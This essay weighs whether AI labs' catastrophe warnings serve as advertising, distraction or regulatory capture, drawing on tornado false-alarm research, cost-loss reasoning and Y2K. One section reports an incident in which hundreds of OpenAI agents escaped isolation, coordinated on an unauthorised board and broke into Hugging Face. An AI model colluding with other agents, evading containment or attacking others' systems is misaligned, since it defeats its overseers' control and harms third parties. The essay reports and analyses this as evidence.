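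Coxon had less to gain from Anthropic's share price than most of his colleagues. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he would benefit if AI companies in general became more valuable. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety so far, but he was worried about what competition would push the labs to do next.

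Critics say that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI, distract people from the harm it already does, and invite rules that suit the companies giving the warnings. These claims depend on different facts, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### Advertising

The charge that warnings are advertising holds only if they lead people to think AI is powerful and to value it more, by enough to outweigh any harm the fear does to the company. Serazio bases the charge on investment, arguing that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks that predictions of disaster impress potential investors. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all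 humans*, claims that venture capitalists put in billions more every time someone raises the alarm, but thinks that at least some companies believe what they say.

Warnings of catastrophe have not scared off investors. Axios reported that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, when Amodei's warnings were already well known. But investors could also look at Anthropic's sales. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) wrote that the company's annual revenue, projected from current sales, had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. A company growing that fast would attract investment without any warnings. Supporting Marcus's claim would require comparing investment after prominent warnings with investment at other times, or comparing labs that warn often with equally successful labs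 that don't.

Warnings may also help a company win customers from its rivals. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Amodei has told Fortune that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers. If warnings make a bank nervous about AI in general, it may prefer the supplier it considers most careful. This requires buyers to think that Anthropic is safer than its competitors, which is a different belief from thinking that AI is powerful.

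Gioino thinks that a company that keeps talking about safety reminds people of danger, and that Amodei is making a mistake airlines learned to avoid. The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this tradition in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

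The bombing would have hurt Pan Am whatever it had advertised, so the older taboo is better evidence, though it may not apply to AI. Passengers who fear a crash can choose not to fly, but cancelling a subscription wouldn't protect customers from the catastrophe Coxon describes. Being dangerous also doesn't make an airline more useful, whereas a model that can break into other people's computers is probably good at other tasks too.

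Frightening people about AI has already created political risks for the companies building it. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, arguing that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. Alexander thinks that warning of catastrophe as a marketing plot would be very bad business, and a company that only wanted sales would have little reason to supply arguments for banning its product.

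The costs and gains of a warning may reach different people at different times. A share offering could make staff and early investors rich within months. A ban would take longer, if it came at all, and would hurt later shareholders and competitors too. So a warning could benefit the people who gave it and still be bad for the industry.

### Do people with nothing to sell agree?

Alexander's other replies address whether the companies' interests explain the warnings. He argues that experts outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, relying mainly on the 2024 survey in which over half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of a terrible outcome. This shows that worry is common among academics, but Alexander cites only one figure for the whole sample. He would need separate figures for academics and company staff to show that the two groups are equally worried.

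The survey's question was also broader than Hubinger's forecast, because it combined human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expected people to survive but lose control of their future could therefore give a high probability. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of an earlier round, in which half of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader answered criticisms of the method and argued that misunderstandings had led people to underrate it.

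Even with a better question, the estimates would depend on who becomes an AI researcher. People who expect AI to achieve little are less likely to spend a career on it, which would push the estimates up, but people who expect it to kill everyone may refuse to work on it, which would push them down. We don't know which effect is larger. The experts also disagree sharply. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* replied that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all", while another worried most about people who ruled out catastrophe as impossible.

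Several of Alexander's independent experts used to work for the companies. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano came from OpenAI. They gave up much of their financial interest when they left, but they may have kept the assumptions that drew them to the labs. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is a better example of an independent expert because, according to Alexander, he was not affiliated with a major AI company.

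Alexander's second argument, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, is strongest for Amodei. Besides the remarks from 2013 and 2017, Alexander cites the New Yorker's account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley said OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Amodei's 2026 plan is similar to Hedley's proposal, so he probably did not devise it just to protect Anthropic.

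Fear of AI also helped create these companies. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour points out that it was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had acquired. By this reasoning, the danger is a reason to invest, because worse people will build the technology if conscientious people don't. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but a company can still use a belief to raise money even if people held that belief before the company existed.

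### Distraction

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and examines. The charge that warnings of catastrophe are a distraction assumes that attention is limited, so concern about extinction displaces concern about the harm AI is doing now. Jones lists copyright theft, bias and environmental damage among the everyday harms that people might suspect the companies of masking. If the charge is right, companies benefit because the public and lawmakers press them less about present problems that would cost money to fix.

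Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract individual readers from the harms AI is already causing. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with opening sentences about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

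The participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested so many hypotheses that some would appear to be confirmed by chance, so they also calculated which results remained statistically significant after correcting for this.

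| What people rated | Study | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Borderline |
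| | June | +0.11 | No |

(The June study also asked about capability on a ten-point scale, where neither change was clear after correction.)

The headlines do not seem to have distracted people from immediate harm. Only one rating for immediate harm fell, and the larger June study did not reproduce the fall. People in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. Reading about one danger may even have made them slightly more worried about AI in general.

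These results are good evidence against the claim that readers forget about bias or job losses when they read about extinction. They are less informative about newspapers, research funders and parliaments, because a person can rate two dangers highly on the same form, but an editor has one front page and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether warnings affect funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could test for an effect on institutions by checking whether work on present harms lost money or parliamentary time after prominent warnings.

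### Rules that suit the leaders

Regulatory capture is when a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also blamed the company for state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups. The argument is that frightened lawmakers pass demanding rules that large companies can afford to follow and small competitors can't.

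Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei answered in more detail. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of start-ups as customers and would prefer a single national standard to a patchwork of state laws.

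The exemption is a strong reply to the charge about small companies, because a law can hardly drive out companies it doesn't apply to. It is weaker evidence about competition among the largest labs, since a lab can gain from rules that force its rivals to adopt what it already does. Sacks had interests as well, because he is a venture capitalist and start-up investors tend to gain from lighter regulation. Johnston (2026) argues more broadly in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders promoted the claim that AI warnings were a paid influence campaign, and that these insiders had their own motives for wanting AI left unregulated.

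The 2026 proposals are harder to defend against the charge than SB 53. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks all of his proposals benefit Anthropic, which Karpf says was winning the AI race. A speed limit usually favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, and a new rule makes both work at half speed. The second lab now needs a year to reach the point where the first lab is today. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may make labs more willing to agree, but it also means Anthropic gave up little by proposing the plan, so the proposal is weak evidence of its sincerity.

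Karpf also doubts that the embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires those supervisors. Evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fraction of their pay may eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it failed to police.

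Other critics disagree about whether the warnings lead to too much regulation or too little. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence drives decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantial sign that Anthropic is slowing down. Weak rules would not keep competitors out, although a company might propose them hoping to avoid stricter ones.

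Amodei has since moved some way towards meeting these objections. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and outlined legislation that would require them, along with audits, risk assessments and speed limits. A legal requirement would partly answer Karpf's complaint about supervisors whom companies admit voluntarily. Whether the law would favour Anthropic depends on details such as who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and how strict the speed limits are.

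### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face produced some evidence for the warnings from outside the companies. We would not expect much evidence of that kind if the warnings were only advertising. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over several days and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI, and that roughly 700 agents meant to be isolated from each other had found a way to work together.

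The investigators still depended on OpenAI for access, and they came from organisations already worried about AI. Karpf quotes a critic, SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and too dependent on Anthropic's goodwill to be a real check on that company, and similar doubts could apply to METR's work at OpenAI. But the attack affected another company's computers, and OpenAI had little reason to welcome a report that its isolation measures had failed. Marx says stories of escaping agents impress investors, but even if this one did, the break-in still happened.

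The incident also weakens some of the sceptics' arguments. In October Jones listed loss of control among the fears that had not come true, although three months earlier OpenAI had lost control, on a limited scale, of hundreds of agents. Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that alarming predictions confuse how people describe a model with what happens inside it. That may be right as philosophy, but the agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not they had such goals.

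This break-in came nowhere near causing human extinction, and Amodei acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He then predicted that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because he wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of this, the absence of such an attack would not prove him wrong. METR's investigation supports his description of what the agents did in July, but his forecast also depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether safeguards improve. Amodei was also writing about a competitor's accident, although he acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

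### Listening to an interested source

Serazio's view that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" fits this evidence better than the idea of a deliberate plot. Coxon's posts were probably sincere and may still have made Anthropic's technology sound more valuable to investors. Nobody has shown how large that effect was, or whether it outweighed the harm to Anthropic from frightening voters and lawmakers.

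Besides asking whether a warning helps the company that gives it, a listener can ask what evidence would remain if the company had said nothing. We would still know that agents had attacked Hugging Face even if nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI had said so. Hubinger's 10% estimate would have much less support, because it would rest on surveys of researchers who disagree with each other and arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

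Listeners can also accept a warning and reject the remedy that comes with it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and concludes that the AI industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. Someone who thinks the warnings are a sales pitch has just as much reason to want inspectors who are not chosen or paid by the labs.

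## How much trust does a false alarm cost?

When an AI company warns of a harm that never arrives, people may be slower to believe its next warning. Nobody appears to have measured this cry-wolf effect for AI companies. Most of the evidence on it comes from tornado warnings in the United States, where about 75% of warnings are false alarms (the "false alarm ratio"). Surveys have produced mixed results on whether a high ratio makes people ignore warnings, but experiments mostly find that false alarms reduce trust somewhat.

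### From the laboratory to tornadoes

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz brought the fable into research with the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In the laboratory experiments, people expected a painful shock that Breznitz then cancelled. According to Nautilus, every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy. Later researchers asked whether people outside a laboratory also stop acting on warnings.

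Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios, controlling for other influences such as each tornado's strength and how much notice people had. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries when the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas). They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so they had to infer from the casualties that fewer people had taken shelter.

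*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) matched a large regional survey with the records of the National Weather Service, the government agency that issues tornado warnings. People's experience of warning errors partly explained how accurate they thought the warnings were. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the agency less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves if warned. That response was to a hypothetical warning, however, and people may act differently in a real storm.

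*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) draws on 804 telephone interviews about what people did in 17 real tornado events between 2008 and 2010. Each interview took place within about a month of the event. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. If half the people in one county acted, the estimate implies that about 45% would act in a similar county whose ratio was 10 percentage points higher.

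Yet the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed did not seem to know how often their warnings were wrong. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict people's ratings, and the ratings did not predict what people did. The researchers urged caution about their results, partly because only 11% of the households in their sample took part.

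Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found almost the opposite. They ran four online surveys with 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, people thought 39% of their local tornado warnings were false alarms, when the true figure was about 87%. The true figure did not predict whether people had taken action, but those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

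Lim and colleagues also asked people how a false alarm would affect their response to the next warning. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, so some must have agreed with both. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude, and were no angrier than they had been during the warning. Lim and colleagues concluded that worries about false alarms making the public complacent "may be overblown".

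| Study | What it measured | Where false alarms were more common | When people thought false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | More casualties | Not studied |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Response to an imagined warning | People saw warnings as less accurate | Less trust and a weaker response |
| Trainor and colleagues | Action after a recent warning | Less action | No clear effect |
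| Lim and colleagues | Action people remembered taking | No clear effect | Slightly more action |

### Why the results conflict

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the surveys by Lim and colleagues were large enough to detect an effect as big as the one Trainor and colleagues estimated. But Trainor and colleagues asked about one warning from the past few weeks, while Lim and colleagues asked about a past tornado that could have happened longer ago, so their respondents may have forgotten what they did.

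They also studied different places. Lim and colleagues studied the Southeast, where false alarms are so common that about 30% of their participants lived in counties where no tornado warning in five years had been followed by a confirmed tornado. Warnings were usually right in so few places that Lim and colleagues could learn little about how people there behave. Trainor and colleagues covered places as varied as Oklahoma, Denver and the Bronx, which differ in much more than their false alarm ratios. Unlike Lim and colleagues, they did not adjust for income or state.

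Those other differences may matter, because it is odd that a county's false alarm ratio would change how people act without changing what they think the ratio is. Perhaps people who have sheltered for nothing several times lose the habit without keeping count. Or perhaps counties with many false alarms have something else in common that makes people less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues acknowledged that "parts of the causal puzzle" were still missing.

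Researchers and the public also disagree about what a false alarm is. The National Weather Service counts one whenever no tornado touches down in the warned area during the warning period. Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term themselves:

| What people meant by a false alarm | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted | 41.1% |
| A warning with no good reason behind it | 35.2% |
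| Did not know | 8.5% |
| A test or fault in the warning system | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

A tornado that passes just outside the warned area is officially a false alarm, but people who see the damage on the news may be glad of the warning. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues, 2007) argued that the official measure misrepresents both the number of real false alarms and the skill of forecasters. The public rarely learns that a warning was officially a false alarm, because the National Weather Service has no routine way of announcing it. People judge from what they see and hear, so their impressions can easily differ from the official record.

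Asking people how common false alarms are doesn't solve this problem, because their answers may depend on how much they already trust the forecasters. Trainor and colleagues found in interviews that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer. So some of the link that Ripberger and colleagues found between perceived errors and distrust could run the other way, with distrustful people remembering more errors. The odd result from Lim and colleagues may have a similar explanation, since someone who goes to the basement at every warning has more occasions to notice that nothing happened.

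People can trust a warning and still fail to take shelter. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia in January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat and tried to respond to it, but many had nowhere safe to go. Eleven of the dead were in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. Casualty figures like Simmons and Sutter's can therefore reflect poor housing as well as distrust, if the two occur in the same places.

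### What experiments found

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers decide who receives the false alarms. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,000 people in the United Kingdom played through ten imaginary seasons. They had 500 points (worth £5) in each season and lost them all if the weather was extreme and they had not bought protection. Before each season, they saw a forecast and said how much they would pay for protection. The computer then chose one season at random to determine their real payment, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

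One group saw accurate probabilities for the first nine seasons, and about 25% of its warnings were false alarms. A second group received too many warnings, about 58% of them false alarms. A third received too few, so extreme seasons often came without warning. In the tenth season everyone saw accurate probabilities, so any difference between the groups reflected their earlier experience.

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
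|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many false alarms | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too many missed events | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced the amount people offered for protection after a warning by about 8%, which Hembach-Stunden and colleagues considered a small effect. But the effect lasted, as false alarms in the first three seasons reduced the final offer about as much as false alarms in the last three. Missed events made people spend more on protection whether or not they had received a warning, so a forecaster can't keep people's trust simply by not issuing warnings.

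LeClerc and Joslyn found a cry-wolf effect in an earlier experiment, described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). They asked 354 students to run a company that salted icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Some students received advice to salt that was wrong 64% of the time. Others received nine more false alarms, so their advice to salt was wrong 68% of the time. The second group trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made less money, but the effect was only moderate.

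False alarms may reduce trust more when people can easily stop listening. In *Check or reject?* (von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues, 2025), 265 people used a fire-warning app for two weeks. False alarms reduced their trust in the app and their intention to use it. This setting is closer to daily life than an imaginary season, but people who intend to stop using an app may still follow its warning in a real fire.

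### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argues that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Its evidence is that college students said bad news about nuclear power would change their trust much more than good news would. If the same is true of warnings, one false alarm could undo the trust gained from several correct ones.

Later surveys mostly found the same asymmetry but also showed that existing opinions matter. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and again found that bad events affected trust more than good ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reported two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply. People's reactions depended on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already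 trusted the industry. Someone who already distrusts AI companies may therefore see a false alarm as confirming their distrust and dismiss a correct warning as luck.

The asymmetry can also be reasonable. Both well-run and badly run nuclear plants get through most days without an accident, so people learn little from a quiet day about which kind they live near, and much more from an accident. False alarms differ from accidents because even careful forecasters produce many of them. How much trust a source should lose after a false alarm depends on how much more often bad sources produce them than good ones do.

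### Why an interested source may pay more

A false alarm from a weather service may make people doubt the forecasters' competence. When a company gives a false alarm about a product it sells, people may also doubt its honesty. Weather forecasters can face that suspicion too, and one person in the study by Trainor and colleagues defined a false alarm by saying "they lied to us". But a company with shares to sell gives people a more obvious reason to suspect it of lying.

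Suspicion grows with each false alarm. Suppose there are 200 warners and nobody can tell which are honest. Half are honest, and their warnings are wrong half the time. The other half are promoters, who warn whenever it suits them and are wrong nine times in ten. After everyone has given one warning, 50 honest warners and 90 promoters have raised a false alarm, so the chance that a warner who raised one is honest is 50 in 140, or 36%. After a second round, 25 honest warners and 81 promoters have been wrong twice, and the chance falls to 24%.

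| False alarms so far | Chance that the warner is honest | Chance that the next warning is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| One | 36% | 24% |
| Two | 24% | 19% |

In this example, the whole loss of trust comes from doubt about the warner's motives. If both kinds of warner were wrong equally often, false alarms would not be evidence about honesty, and the chance would stay at 50%. If everyone already knew that a warner was honest and wrong half the time, its next warning would still have a 50% chance of being true, however many false alarms it had raised.

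False alarms reduce trust in the warner more than they reduce the credibility of the next warning. After two false alarms, the chance that the warner is honest has fallen by about half, but the chance that the next warning is true has fallen only from 30% to 19%. For a serious enough harm, a 19% chance could still justify precautions. At least with these numbers, someone who ignores the warning completely because the company "has done this before" is overreacting to the evidence.

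A correct warning would repair the damage quickly. If a warner who had been wrong twice was right the third time, the chance that the warner was honest would rise from 24% to 61%, because promoters are so seldom right. Trust is easier to gain than to lose here, the reverse of Slovic's rule. A lab that warns of catastrophe can't sensibly hope to be proved right, but it can make smaller claims that people can check sooner. For example, outside testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about the hacking skills of Claude Mythos, which gave people some reason to take the company's other warnings seriously.

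These error rates are invented, and no study described here compares false alarms from interested and disinterested sources. An interested source might lose less credibility in practice if people already expected little honesty from it. For example, a reader who is already 90% sure that a company is a promoter becomes only about 94% sure after a false alarm.

### What reduces the loss

Giving a probability with a warning seems to help. In the road-salting experiment, adding the probability of freezing made students follow the advice more and improved their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that people who had experienced many false alarms still offered more for protection when the stated probability was higher. The stated probability affected their offers more than their experience of past errors did.

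People who issue warnings may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that presenting uncertainty as a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements reduced it more. The experiments concerned present facts, such as unemployment figures, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of disaster.

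People who attach a probability to a warning can also keep trust they deserve to lose, because one outcome can hardly show whether a figure such as Evan Hubinger's 10% was careful or made up. Readers need many forecasts to tell the difference. If a lab gave each of 50 unrelated incidents a 10% chance of happening in the next year, about five should happen if its figures are sound. If none happened, or 20 did, readers would have good reason to doubt those figures.

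Explaining a false alarm afterwards may help too. Mackie, in the briefing note *False Alarms and Near Misses*, advises warning agencies that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was wrong. A single false alarm also has a different effect from a series of them. This advice is based on earlier research rather than a new experiment, but it fits the definitions that Trainor and colleagues collected, which show that many people already distinguish a reasonable warning from an unjustified one. An explanation helps them decide which they have heard.

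Explaining a false alarm won't satisfy everyone. In January 2018, a Hawaii state agency mistakenly warned people of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct the alert. In a later survey reported by Nautilus, at least one person said they could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be more willing to take precautions next time.

AI companies rarely review their old warnings in this way. Jack Clark did so for GPT-2, but only five years later, after he had left OpenAI. When a lab issues a warning, it could commit to publishing a similar review on a fixed date, whether or not the harm has occurred.

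### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

A tornado warning gives a place and a time, and people soon find out whether a tornado came. The counties that Lim and colleagues studied had about 13 tornado warnings each over five years, so residents could gain some experience of them. Many AI warnings have no clear place or date. Even a warning with a deadline, such as Jacob Coxon's, may take years to test, and critics may lose patience before then.

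People may therefore know even less about the records of the AI companies they judge than Americans know about the record of their local tornado warnings. Headlines exaggerated OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, for instance, but much of the resulting loss of trust still falls on OpenAI. A company can also lose trust because of another company's warnings if the public thinks of them all as "the AI industry". The tornado studies can't show how large that effect is, because the National Weather Service issues all the official warnings.

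The National Weather Service sells nothing to the people it warns, and most of them can spend half an hour in a basement without losing much. People who warn about AI often ask governments to slow down a whole industry, so there is more reason to demand good evidence before acting, even when the source is completely trusted.

Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people in Washington State, may be a closer comparison, because its siren warns of a disaster that residents have not experienced. The town lies below a 200-foot dam, and the siren raised eight false alarms between 2020 and 2024. During the first, cars filled the roads out of town. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site when the alarm sounded and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident, Collienne Becker, said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, though she thought waiting was probably the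 wrong decision. But the local senior centre said the false alarms had made it better prepared to evacuate.

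## When is a warning that did not come true a mistake?

A warning can be a false alarm and still have been the right decision, because the warner has to decide before anyone knows what will happen. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the warner knew at the time and how much was at stake.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L. As Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*, people should take it when the probability of the harm exceeds C/L. If the precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A 10% risk is twice that, so someone who knows of it should warn people, although nine such warnings in ten will be false alarms. Over 100 occasions with a 10% risk, the costs would be:

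| | Precautions | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People act on every warning | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| People never act | 0 | 200 | 200 |

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, answering the boy costs $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the risk is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his warnings are false. Roulston and Smith suggest his mistake was perhaps to "overestimate the rationality of the villagers".

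If false alarms make people stop responding, a forecaster may do better to warn only when the probability is higher. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, the best threshold for recommending a very cheap precaution rises to about 58%. But waiting helps little when the danger is rare and people respond only to near-certain warnings, because forecasters are hardly ever that certain. An AI lab that waited until it was 58% sure of a catastrophe might never issue a warning.

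The rule also depends on whose costs are counted. A company that gains as much from the publicity as it spends on the precaution has a C of zero, so it would warn at any risk, however small. Its estimate of the risk could be honest even if the precaution isn't worth the cost to everyone else. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters give the probability and let people apply their own costs.

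The rule is least useful for the largest harms. If a loss is a million times the cost of the precaution, the rule is to act on any risk above one in a million, but nobody can reliably estimate a risk that small for something that has never happened.

### Outcome bias

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in five studies of medical decisions and gambles (*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, 1988). In the first, 20 students rated decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but killed 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

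Twenty students rated decisions in cases that differed only in the outcome. Across 140 pairs of ratings, they rated the successful decision higher in 44% and the unsuccessful one higher in 9%. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found this outcome bias, according to FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

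The studies of gambles are closer to the case of a false alarm. People judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option would have turned out badly, and less favorably when it would have turned out well. Taking a precaution means rejecting the option of doing nothing. When no harm comes, doing nothing seems as if it would have been fine, so the precaution looks foolish.

Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey told their students all the relevant probabilities, so the students could learn nothing from the outcome about the quality of the decision. When decision-makers know things that their judges don't, a bad outcome may be a sign that they had poor reasons, and judges have more reason to rely on outcomes if the decision-makers have a motive to mislead them. A lab that withholds a model can have both private knowledge and a motive to mislead. Readers should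 ignore whether the harm occurred if they can see all the lab's evidence, but otherwise they may reasonably count a false alarm against the lab.

### The year 2000 problem

A precaution can also prevent the harm, in which case the warning was right but looks like a false alarm. This is the prevention paradox: a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. (Epidemiologists also use the name for a different idea, that a measure can help a population a great deal while helping each person very little.)

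The best-known example in computing is the year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so some systems could not tell 2000 from 1900. By the late 1990s people were predicting everything from billing errors to the collapse of society. The United States spent more than $100 billion on preparations, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, cites estimates of up to $500 billion worldwide.

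Very little failed when the year 2000 began. Baptist Press reported glitches at some American nuclear plants and an outage of a few hours in a Pentagon satellite intelligence system. Quiggin writes that Australia and New Zealand reported nothing worse in the first hours of the new year than a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired a Senate committee on Y2K, thought problems abroad were underreported because people were embarrassed to talk about them. The committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted".

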